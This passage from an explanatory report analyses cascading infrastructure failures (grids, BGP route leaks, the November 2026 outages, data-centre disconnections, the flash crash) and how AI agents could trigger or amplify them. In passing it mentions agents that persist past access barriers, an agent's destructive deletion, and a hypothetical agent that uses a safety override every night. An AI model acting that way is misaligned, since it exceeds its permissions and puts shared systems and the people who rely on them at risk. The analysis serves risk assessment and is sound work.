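The figure of 7.5 per cent isn't a target for engineers, because sand doesn't follow the laws of electricity. But UCTE makes a similar point about load. European countries connected their grids to help one another in emergencies, and growing trade then led operators to run the lines closer to their limits. The Italian and French regulators deny that this trade caused Italy's separation and blame the way the Swiss operators managed it.

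### Links that help control a cascade

A communication network can also help operators stop a cascade. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) includes this benefit in a simulation of the 2,383-node Polish power grid. Power flows and overloads work much as in Hines and colleagues' model. But every simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from the nodes it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines.

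Korkali and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random and recorded how often the grid could still supply at least half of the original demand. They then varied the share of power nodes with a communication link, under three assumptions about how failures cross between the networks.

| Version | What happens when part of a network fails | Effect of adding links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | Communication nodes always keep working, thanks to reliable batteries | Safer |
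| Intermediate | A communication node's chance of failing equals the share of local demand that has lost power | Safer |
| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version, but supply and demand at a power node also stop if its communication node fails | More dangerous |

Korkali and colleagues also ran Buldyrev's model on the same grid, where every increase in linking made collapse more likely. The crucial difference is that a power station that loses contact with the control centre fails in Buldyrev's model but keeps running without central control in the ideal and intermediate versions, which Korkali and colleagues consider more realistic. Grid operators mostly use purpose-built communication networks with batteries, and a substation doesn't switch itself off because a data link has failed.

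In all three versions, the safest grid had either all the links or none, whereas in the sandpile model an intermediate number was safest. Like the other power-flow models, the simulation leaves out changes in voltage. Its control centre also always has correct measurements and chooses the best response, so the benefits of linking are probably smaller in practice.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas in February 2021, failures passed in both directions between the gas and electricity systems. Many Texan power plants burn gas, and many gas wells, compressors and processing plants run on electricity. Severe cold froze equipment in both systems while demand for heating rose sharply. Early on 15 February the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered blackouts to bring demand down to the remaining supply, and the grid came within five minutes of a total collapse.

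The blackouts cut power to some of the gas facilities, which then delivered less gas. Gas-fired power plants ran short of fuel, so the grid had even less electricity. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died.

Part of the problem was paperwork. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, and try to spare them when they have to cut power. A joint inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that most of the gas production and processing facilities it surveyed were not registered as critical or otherwise protected. Utilities therefore cut power to gas sites that their own electricity supply depended on. Some gas facilities had even joined a programme that paid customers to disconnect in an emergency.

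The cold did more damage than this loop. Gas production was already falling before the blackouts began. The inquiry attributed about 44 per cent of power plant failures to freezing and 31 per cent to fuel problems, some of which also came from frozen wells. The disaster was therefore largely a common-mode failure, which the dependence between gas and power made worse.

Texas is closer to Korkali's vulnerable version than Italy is, because an electric compressor without backup power stops as soon as its supply fails. But operators in Texas could choose which areas to disconnect, so a complete list of critical sites would have removed some of the harmful dependence without new cables or power plants. The state later passed a law requiring officials to identify and map critical gas facilities.

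### If a user's agent causes the first failure

In these models, the cause of the first failure makes no difference, so a server that an agent disables by mistake is one lost node, just like a server lost to a flood. With four links per node, Buldyrev's equation implies that losing one random node from an undamaged pair of networks stops about 1.2 nodes in each network on average, including the lost node itself. If 38 per cent of the nodes are already lost, the next loss stops about 4.8. Even under this pessimistic model, one careless deletion is very unlikely to bring down two healthy networks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar pattern in real blackouts, where a trivial event such as contact with a tree led to disaster only when combined with other problems, such as equipment already out of service.

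An agent with an administrator's login could disable many nodes at once, and might reach 39 per cent of one company's servers. An agent with an ordinary user's login wouldn't reach that share of a national grid. We can't use the models to estimate how likely any such accident is, because they contain no data on agents' mistakes. Rosato and colleagues also note that infrastructure owners often keep the necessary technical data confidential.

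The models also leave out wrong commands. In all of them, a node either works properly or stops, but an agent can leave a system running with the wrong settings. Korkali and colleagues found that links to a control centre reduce the risk when the centre sends good instructions. If an agent changed the centre's settings by mistake, the same links would carry bad instructions to every node they reach. The finding that more links make a grid safer doesn't extend to links an agent can misuse.

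An agent could also cause a paperwork problem like the one in Texas. Suppose an office worker at a utility asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. A gas company has two records for the same compressor station, one for billing and one that marks the site as critical. The agent deletes the second because it is older. Power and billing continue as normal, so nobody notices until the next severe winter, when the utility has to cut power and the station is no longer listed as critical. No agent is known to have done this, and the gaps in the Texas lists came from people's omissions.

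## How have ordinary mistakes caused large outages?

Routine work has started several very large outages. In the best-documented cases, someone with a good reason to change a system made a mistake, the usual checks missed it, and the surrounding network couldn't absorb the effects. No published investigation has attributed these outages to an AI agent, but they show that an honest mistake can spread far and that the damage depends heavily on the condition of the network that day.

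### Arizona and San Diego, September 2011

On 8 September 2011, Arizona Public Service, an electricity company, sent a technician to a substation near Yuma to isolate a capacitor bank, equipment that helps a long power line carry more power. According to a joint report by FERC and NERC, he had done this kind of switching about a dozen times. He had a written list of steps, which the control room read to him, having him repeat each one before he began.

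Partway through the job, while arranging for a crew to help with a later step, he noted the time against the wrong line of the list. When he looked at the list again, he skipped two steps, one of which would have given the current a path around the capacitor bank. Without that path, the current arced across the gap when he cranked open a switch, and automatic protection disconnected the 500-kilovolt line that carried power from Arizona towards San Diego. The control room had confirmed all the steps in advance, so nobody was confirming each one as he carried it out.

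The loss of this line shouldn't have blacked out a city. It had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without starting a cascade. But 8 September was hot, demand was high for the season, and some generators and lines were out of service for maintenance. Power shifted to smaller lines belonging to neighbouring companies, and within 40 seconds two transformers in California's Coachella Valley overloaded and tripped. Software at the Imperial Irrigation District, which ran the transformers, had already calculated that losing one would overload the other, but the district's operator wasn't watching the results.

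More equipment tripped over the next eleven minutes, until San Diego depended on a single route from the north. An automatic scheme then cut that route because the current was too high. About 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California lost power, some for up to 12 hours.

FERC and NERC found that the grid had not met the N-1 criterion that afternoon. The operators hadn't realised this, partly because each company could see too little of its neighbours' networks. The technician's mistake triggered the outage, but a lightning strike that disconnected the same line would probably have had much the same effect.

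### The European grid split, November 2006

On 4 November 2006 the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double power line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass underneath. E.ON had planned to do this at 1 a.m. the next day and had studied the effects for that time. The shipyard then asked to move the passage three hours earlier. E.ON agreed but told the neighbouring operators only that evening, too late for them to reduce the cross-border electricity trade scheduled for those hours.

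E.ON's staff switched off the line at about 21:38. UCTE's investigation found that the staff had not calculated whether the grid could then survive another loss, and had relied on experience instead. A few minutes later RWE, the neighbouring operator, phoned to warn them about the limit on a line joining the two networks. The protection at RWE's end would trip this line at a lower current than at E.ON's end, and E.ON's control room did not have the right figure.

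The current rose further, and at 22:10 E.ON's staff connected two busbars, the heavy conductors that join lines at a substation. They expected this to reduce the current on the overloaded line by about 80 amps. Because they were in a hurry, they did not simulate the change or consult RWE. UCTE's later simulation showed that the change raised the current by 67 amps, and the line tripped immediately.

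Other lines across the continent tripped within about 20 seconds, and the European grid split into three parts. The western part was short by roughly 9,000 megawatts, so automatic systems disconnected customers to bring demand down to supply. More than 15 million households lost power, and operators restored it within about two hours.

The grid was weaker after the planned disconnection but kept working for half an hour. The attempted repair then caused the collapse because staff had misjudged its effect. As at Three Mile Island, properly trained people made a problem worse while trying to correct it.

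### The route leak, June 2019

The companies that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. When several announcements cover the same address, routers choose the most specific one. If one company announces a block of 4,096 addresses and another announces the same block as two halves of 2,048, traffic goes to the second company. The protocol itself does not check whether that company is authorized to receive it.

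DQE Communications, a small internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a route optimiser, an automatic tool that split other companies' address blocks into smaller ones so that DQE could steer its own outgoing traffic more precisely. The resulting routes were useful inside DQE's network but wrong everywhere else. On 24 June 2019 they reached one of DQE's customers, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies, which was also a customer of Verizon. Allegheny's equipment passed the routes to Verizon, which passed them on to much of the internet.

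Traffic for thousands of address blocks, including some of Amazon's, then headed towards a metals company whose connection could not carry it. The disruption lasted about two hours, and at its worst Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, lost about 15 per cent of its worldwide traffic. Its engineers had trouble reaching anyone at Verizon who could help, but they reached DQE by phone, and DQE stopped sending the routes to Allegheny.

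DQE, Allegheny or Verizon could have stopped the leak with a filter. Verizon's failure to do so mattered most because so many other networks accepted its routes. Verizon could have capped the number of routes it took from Allegheny, since a manufacturer has only a few addresses of its own to announce. It could also have checked the routes against signed public records. Cloudflare's signed records ruled out address blocks as small as the ones in the leak. Cloudflare was a victim and is hardly neutral about Verizon, but anyone could see the wrong routes in public routing data.

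The DQE leak is the closest precedent for an inexperienced user with an agent. DQE's staff were professional network operators, but they used a powerful optimiser that made changes by itself, and they did not foresee what those changes would do outside their own network. Most of the routers that spread the leak were working properly but following a wrong instruction, a kind of failure that the models of linked networks leave out. Unlike an agent, an optimiser does only one kind of job, so an engineer can learn which mistakes to expect from it.

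### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email and its Teams messaging service failed in more than 70 countries, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. In a preliminary report, Microsoft traced the outage to a July update of the gateway servers that handle users' traffic (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update contained a defect called lock contention, in which parts of a program hold one another up while waiting to use the same resource. Under heavy load this used up a server's processing power and memory.

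Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect is worse on newer machines with more cores, so the tests missed it. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The day before the November outage, an unrelated fault took nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity out of service. If traffic divided evenly, each remaining server would have had about 16 per cent more work. Microsoft Teams then switched its traffic to the same gateway, which also carries the Exchange Online email service. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next working server, which had the same defect. At the worst point, within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

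The outage was a cascade made possible by a common-mode weakness, a defect that the servers shared. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they came back, as happens in metastable failures. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was months old, so its engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

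### The FAA ground stop

A day later, a router installation led to the longest nationwide halt to US flights since September 2001. The contractor L3Harris runs the network that carries radar and radio signals for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US air traffic. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fibre, and the work included installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

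According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, then returned on 13 November. The router still had trouble configuring itself because of a fault in the fibre line that the technician didn't know about. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

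Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports the FAA's figure of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is light traffic for a modern website, but it destabilised the FAA's older equipment. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and the FAA stopped departures from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely.

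The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The flood seems to have continued only while its source was connected, unlike the overload at Microsoft, which restarted as soon as servers came back. Identifying the source sooner could therefore have shortened the ground stop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately and that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris far better, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor.

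The parties disagree about what caused the fault. Bedford blames a flawed line and a bad installation, while Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured the router, according to Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says the change from copper to fibre made it worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says the device worked as the installer had configured it. These explanations could all be partly true, because a device can follow its settings and still flood an older network that nobody tested it with under those conditions.

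Inexperience doesn't explain the accident. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that, according to officials, the technician had done the same work many times and L3Harris had installed the same devices at least 68 times without problems. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because 68 successes in a row would happen about half the time even if each installation had a one-in-100 chance of causing trouble. It also provides little evidence about the risk at a site with a hidden fault in its line.

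News reports put the number of cancelled flights anywhere from nearly 10,000 to nearly 20,000. The FAA counted about 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026). The agency cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted about 18,000 from 13 to 16 November, according to Inquisitr, citing the news agency UPI.

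The FAA dated its account 15 November, so FlightAware's count covers a longer period. This may not explain the whole gap, because Duffy expected schedules to be almost back to normal by the 16th. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) puts the number of flights "disrupted" at more than 18,000, which could include delays. The evidence supports a range of about 12,000 to 18,000 cancellations, some of which would have happened anyway.

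### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages between 12 and 17 November. Some politicians and security companies blamed a rush to install software updates that fix security flaws. AI models now find such flaws much faster, and companies want to fix them before attackers can use them. The table compares this claim with the published explanations.

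| Organisation | Published explanation | Evidence of a hurried security patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | A defect from July, lost capacity and extra traffic | None; the update had run for over three months |
| FAA | A new router flooded an old network | None |
| Workday | A disaster-recovery site wrote to live databases | None |
| Anthropic | No cause given | None |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | None |
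| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Second-hand statements |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language | An official explanation |
| Apple | An internal update | Purpose of the update not given |
| Marriott | No cause given | None |

Published reports explicitly connect only one of the nine incidents, the NSA's, to patching. The patch was meant to fix flaws that became known the month before, and it slowed the agency's classified internal network. This is direct evidence that a security fix can disrupt an important system, as the faulty CrowdStrike update had already shown on a much larger scale in 2024, but it is not evidence about the other eight incidents.

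The evidence that badly installed patches caused the bank outages is secondhand. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked both the NSA's trouble and "banking outages" to such patches. It also cites a *Washington Sun* report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug. A patch could have introduced that bug, but the bank has not publicly said so.

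Walker (2026) writes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that most of the outages have been attributed to patching, but the explanations in the same article don't support this. Chase cites a bug, United a technology problem, the FAA a flood of traffic and Microsoft an old defect. Microsoft's defect did arrive in an update, but the update had passed its load tests and run for months, so it is a poor example of a fix rushed out that week.

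Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records for other employers, had an outage involving its disaster-recovery site, a second copy of the system kept ready in case the first fails. Services at that site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, which left the data inconsistent. Hochstein found no public report from Workday, but one of the articles he lists traces the outage to a backup test. A barrier that let the second site read live data without changing it could have prevented the problem.

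Hurried patching could have caused some recent outages that nobody has explained yet. Bank of America has assigned 3,000 staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes some of the recent outages to a "deluge of patches", although his company sells products to organisations with this problem.

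Amit Shah, head of the AI company InstaLILY, described to Forlini how such a patch goes wrong. A tool finds the flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. That person counts as an inexperienced user here, even with a long career in security.

Downdetector, a website where people report services that aren't working, received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, about four times the usual number. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company Ookla, said the clustering of outages looked like "a bit of a coincidence" and that nothing really linked them.

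Downdetector counts an outage as large if it brings more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. Large outages usually happen a little more than once a week, but that week there were four. If they happen independently, at an average of 1.1 a week, about one week in 39 would have four or more by chance, so a year would normally include at least one such week. In the previous twelve months, Christmas week and a week in June had both been worse. The count for the previous 30 days was ordinary because October had been quiet. Large outages have become rarer since about 2022.

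This calculation shows that a shared cause isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule one out. Downdetector records complaints, so its data don't show what caused an outage. Many small outages could share a cause without changing the count of large ones. On 17 November the site flagged 67 US services, compared with 16 on a typical day, and heavy patching might have contributed to some of those. For the large outages, coincidence fits the published explanations better, since a router in Arkansas and a July defect at Microsoft have nothing obvious in common.

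### How often does human error start an outage?

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, has estimated that human error plays a part in two-thirds to four-fifths of outages. Its 2022 outage analysis found that nearly 40 per cent of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. In about 85 per cent of those outages, staff had not followed a procedure or the procedure was flawed. The figures come partly from surveys of managers, who may be more willing to blame an employee than a design they approved.

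A narrower definition gives a lower figure. A 2003 study of three large internet services by Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson found that operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of them but accounted for well under half of all failures.

Estimates of how many outages involve human error differ partly because some investigators look further back than others. In the Arizona case, one investigator might record a technician's error, and another might record a grid that could not survive the loss of one line. Microsoft's outage began with a software defect, but people had decided which machines to test. Almost any outage involves human error if decisions made months earlier count, so the highest estimates are a poor guide to how many outages begin with a mistake on the day.

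Changes are easier to count than errors, and Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes to a live system. All the outages described in detail here also came from changes, if a July update that failed in November counts as one. But Google's figure comes from one company that changes its software constantly, and power grids also fail because of storms and worn-out equipment.

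That 70 per cent is the share of outages caused by changes, not the chance that a change will cause an outage. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month and has ten outages, seven of them caused by changes. Only about one change in 1,400 causes an outage. If agents double the number of changes and each is as safe as before, the company can expect 17 outages a month instead of ten. To keep the number at ten, all changes, including the agents', would have to be half as likely to cause an outage, on average.

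### What would an agent change?

An agent would shorten the time in which somebody can notice a mistake. E.ON's staff had half an hour between switching off the line and connecting the busbars, the attempted fix that triggered the European grid split, and RWE phoned them during that time. L3Harris had three weeks between its two visits to El Dorado. People used this time poorly, but they had far more of it than in the PocketOS deletion, which was over in seconds. Once a failure has been triggered, the agent's speed matters less. The European grid split within seconds because of how electricity flows, and it would have split just as fast if an agent had connected the busbars.

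An agent's speed and constant attention could also help prevent outages. The Imperial Irrigation District's software had found the dangerous transformer before the blackout, and an agent assigned to read its results could have noticed the warning while staff were looking at something else. An agent could also have run the simulation that E.ON's staff felt they had no time for. An agent can do both tasks without permission to switch anything, because they involve only reading and calculating.

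The number of attempts could matter more than speed. The technician at El Dorado failed once, then forced the installation through on a later visit. An agent with the same instruction might try dozens of settings in an afternoon. On a live network, each attempt is another change that could flood an old part of the system. Some agents also tend to persist, as OpenAI's test of access barriers showed.

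Skilled people made most of these mistakes, so giving every agent an expert user would not prevent all such mistakes. The Arizona technician understood the procedure but lost his place in it. An agent might be better at keeping its place in a short list, although it can lose an instruction when its context is compacted, as Summer Yue believes hers did.

Expertise helped more once something had gone wrong. RWE's staff knew which line was in danger and whom to phone. DQE's staff understood what Cloudflare was telling them and could withdraw the routes. If the owner of a small company had instead asked an agent to speed up the company's internet connection, and the agent had announced the wrong routes, the owner would probably have noticed only a change in speed. The owner might also have mistaken a stranger's phone call about address blocks for a scam.

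Most inexperienced users have no access to a substation or the FAA's network, so an agent acting for them couldn't repeat those accidents directly. But the route leak needed no special access to Verizon. It began with ordinary equipment at a small provider, passed through a customer's connection, and spread because Verizon accepted the routes it received. If Verizon had filtered them, the damage would probably have stayed with DQE and Allegheny. An agent's mistake could spread the same way wherever a large operator acts on instructions from small customers without checking them.

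## Can many harmless requests add up to a failure?

Many harmless requests can add up to a failure if they all take effect at the same moment. Simple automatic devices have already caused trouble this way, when home routers flooded a university's time server and when dozens of data centres disconnected from the power grid at once. AI agents could do the same because many users run the same model with the same default settings, so their agents may react identically to the same signal. No AI agent took part in those events, so this is an inference from simpler machines.

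### A million cars at midnight

Suppose a million households each ask an agent to charge its car as cheaply as possible. Each car needs two hours at 7 kilowatts. Electricity gets cheaper at midnight, so every agent starts then, and demand jumps by 7,000 megawatts. That is slightly more than the shortfall that brought down Italy's grid in 2003. The cars finish charging at 2 a.m., and demand drops by the same amount.

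If the agents spread the charging evenly over eight hours, the cars use the same energy but the load never exceeds 1,750 megawatts. The agents don't need to coordinate, because if each one picks one of four two-hour slots at random, the load in any slot will usually be within about 6 megawatts of 1,750. The load evens out this way when a large group of agents choose independently instead of following the same signal.

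No household in this example made a mistake, and an expert would have made the same request. Each agent did what its user wanted, and testing any single agent would have revealed no fault. The result resembles a common-mode failure, except that no individual component fails before the grid does.

Sharing a model also changes the effect of real mistakes. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each night of mistakenly charging its car at the evening peak. If the agents' mistakes are independent, about 1,000 cars charge at the wrong time every evening, adding an unnoticed 7 megawatts. If all the agents make the mistake on the same night, each household's risk is the same, but nothing goes wrong for almost three years on average, and then the cars add 7,000 megawatts to the evening peak.

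### The routers that flooded Wisconsin

On the morning of 14 May 2003, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's public time server, which other computers used to set their clocks, received a flood of requests. According to the university's *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (2003), staff thought it was an attack, blocked it within about three hours and expected it to end that day. A month later it was still growing, with more than 250,000 packets arriving every second, compared with a normal peak of about 40,000 for all of the campus's incoming traffic.

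The requests came from Netgear home routers. A programmer had written the address of the university's server into the routers' software. Each router requested the time once a second until it got an answer, then waited between a minute and a day, depending on the model, before its next request. Netgear had made 707,147 of these routers. If each had sent one request a day at a random time, the server would have received about eight requests a second, but it could receive about 700,000 a second if none of the routers got an answer. Blocking the requests protected the campus but also prevented the routers from getting answers, so they kept sending requests, as programs do in a retry storm.

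The owners had little chance of noticing, because their internet connections worked and few knew the router kept time. Netgear released corrected software in July, but neither the company nor the university thought they could rely on customers to install it. The university considered giving up as many as 4,096 of its internet addresses to keep the requests away, or running extra time servers for Netgear's customers. In August, the university was still answering the requests as well as it could.

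Tens of thousands of users can be enough to overload a small service. *The Rising Tide*, a Cambridge paper on traffic floods caused by badly chosen defaults, describes how a Windows clock-setting program called Tardis overwhelmed a web server at Trinity College Dublin in October 2002. The server failed at about 420 requests a second. Some copies of the program requested the time once a minute, and at that rate about 25,000 users would produce that load.

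A popular agent could repeat the Netgear mistake with a more valuable service. Suppose it offers a morning briefing, set by default for 8 a.m., that includes the user's bank balance. If a million users have accounts at the same bank, it receives a million logins at once. Spread over an hour, those logins would average about 278 a second.

The bank might not realise that agents were responsible. Wisconsin's staff could pick out the Netgear requests because they all carried the same unusual port number, 23457. But an agent that uses an ordinary web browser and the customer's own login looks much like the customer. A company could therefore record a surge in agent traffic as a surge in customers, which would make such cases hard to find in public outage reports.

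### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power and that no utility equipment had cut them off.

Two sensible automatic systems had interacted badly. Faults on overhead lines are often brief, so the utility's equipment tries to switch a line back on after a fault. This fault was permanent, so each attempt made the voltage dip again, for less than a tenth of a second. A data centre can cover such a dip with batteries and then return to grid power. But many of the data centres also counted the dips and, after a typical limit of three within a minute, switched to backup power until staff reconnected them by hand. The table uses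 the times NERC recorded.

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Dips within the past minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

About 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. If some of those data centres had used a limit of four dips in a minute, they would have disconnected about five seconds later. With a limit of five, they would have stayed connected, because no minute contained five dips. A limit of three is reasonable for one data centre, since repeated dips may signal worse to come, but it caused a problem for the grid because so many data centres used it.

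The grid withstood the loss. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports the voltage. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved, but its headline is more alarming than NERC's conclusion that neither the voltage nor the frequency had reached a dangerous level.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states. After a line failed, data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected. This raised the voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 megawatts disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two figures. This event was therefore also a short cascade, driven by rising voltage like the one in Spain and Portugal. PJM brought supply and demand back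 within limits in nine minutes.

In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, PJM's Matthew Wharton (2026) says the likely cause was how the data centres handle changes in voltage. Grid operators had already seen this problem with wind and solar plants, whose equipment also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's proposed standards for data centres would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. But Wharton expects NERC's first set of standards to leave out the minimum voltage changes that a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects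 those requirements in 2027.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is an edited version of the official account by the regulators of the US share and futures markets. The account begins with a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. E-Mini contracts follow an index of large US companies.

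The company used a program designed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would increase its sales from about 900 a minute to 2,700, even if there were no new buyers. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

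Prices then moved so far that many firms' trading systems paused automatically. Pausing is sensible for one firm, because the prices might be wrong. But when many firms stopped buying at once, some sell orders had no genuine buyers, and a few shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The pauses are a better example of harmless actions adding up than the sale that began the crash. Each pause was defensible, and the regulators noted that one firm's withdrawal might have had little effect. The sale, however, was exceptionally large, and using a program that ignored price was a poor choice on a volatile day.

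US prosecutors later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of completing them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016), and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

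Sarao's guilty plea doesn't establish how much his orders moved the market. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined all the orders for the E-Mini, including those that never led to a trade. They found that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official account fitted the data. They also found that reports of some share trades ran increasingly late as the crash began. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the late reports, or the rush of trading may have caused the delays, but the data did not settle which.

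Beyond the official account, Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that traders who normally buy in one market and sell in another stopped doing so, leaving the fund company with only the buyers in its own market. In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) found that high-frequency traders in the E-Mini did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their usual trading may have been harmless on an ordinary day but contributed to the crash.

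### Why British car chargers wait

Electric car chargers could cause a sudden jump in demand without any AI. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) explains that many chargers might start together when a cheap tariff begins or when power returns after an outage. To prevent this, the British government requires new home and workplace chargers to wait for a random time before they start charging or change their rate. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) set the default maximum at ten minutes, and each charger picks a new delay, to the nearest second, each time.

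The same regulations make such a jump more likely. A charger must be preset to avoid the weekday peaks, the later of which ends at 10 p.m., unless it comes with an agreement to adjust its charging to the grid's needs. Chargers that follow this default could all start at 10 p.m., a side effect that the random delay partly corrects.

With the delay, the million cars in the midnight example would add about 700 megawatts a minute for ten minutes, instead of 7,000 at once. The average car would wait five minutes. The delay gives the grid's operators and power stations time to respond, but it does not reduce the peak, because all the cars would still be charging by ten past twelve. To lower the peak, the agents would have to spread the starting times over hours. If each agent chose a random time between midnight and 6 a.m., the load would level off at about 2,300 megawatts.

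The rule requires no knowledge from the user because the charger only has to pick a number, which it can do without information about the grid or other chargers. A confirmation prompt would not achieve the same thing, since the obvious answer to "Start charging now?" is yes in every household.

The regulations let the owner cancel the delay, which is safe when a few people do it at different times. But if a user asks for charging to start at exactly midnight, an agent may find the override and use it every night. If a popular agent did this by default, the delay would no longer protect the grid from the chargers of all that agent's users starting at once.

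Developers could add a random delay to other agent tasks, such as the morning briefing. Ordinary software should choose the delay, because a language model may pick some minutes far more often than others when asked for a random one.

### Research on agents that interact

Research from 2025 and 2026 on agents in smart grids, where homes and power companies exchange data and adjust their use of electricity, consists mainly of scenarios, theory and simulation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which agents that trade electricity behave as a herd and make the market unstable, and also considers agents that keep prices high without agreeing to. These scenarios were developed to identify risks and do not show how likely those risks are.

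A period of cheap electricity can attract so much demand that it becomes the new peak. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), which studies people who let agents schedule their energy use, warns that some methods of managing demand may only move the peak. Raising the price as a period fills up can discourage agents from choosing it. But if every agent plans from yesterday's prices, they may all move from midnight to 2 a.m. one day and back the next. According to the paper, the most successful arrangements usually have a central party, often the utility, that uses prices to guide everyone.

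*Functional role of synchronization* (2025), a paper on control theory, treats avoiding simultaneous action as a design goal. Its example is a large group of electric water heaters, which can shift when they use power because hot water stores energy. The controller must keep the water within its temperature limits while minimising the chance that the heaters synchronise. With a further adjustment, the heaters' total demand can closely follow a signal from the grid operator and help balance the grid, though no single heater has to follow the signal.

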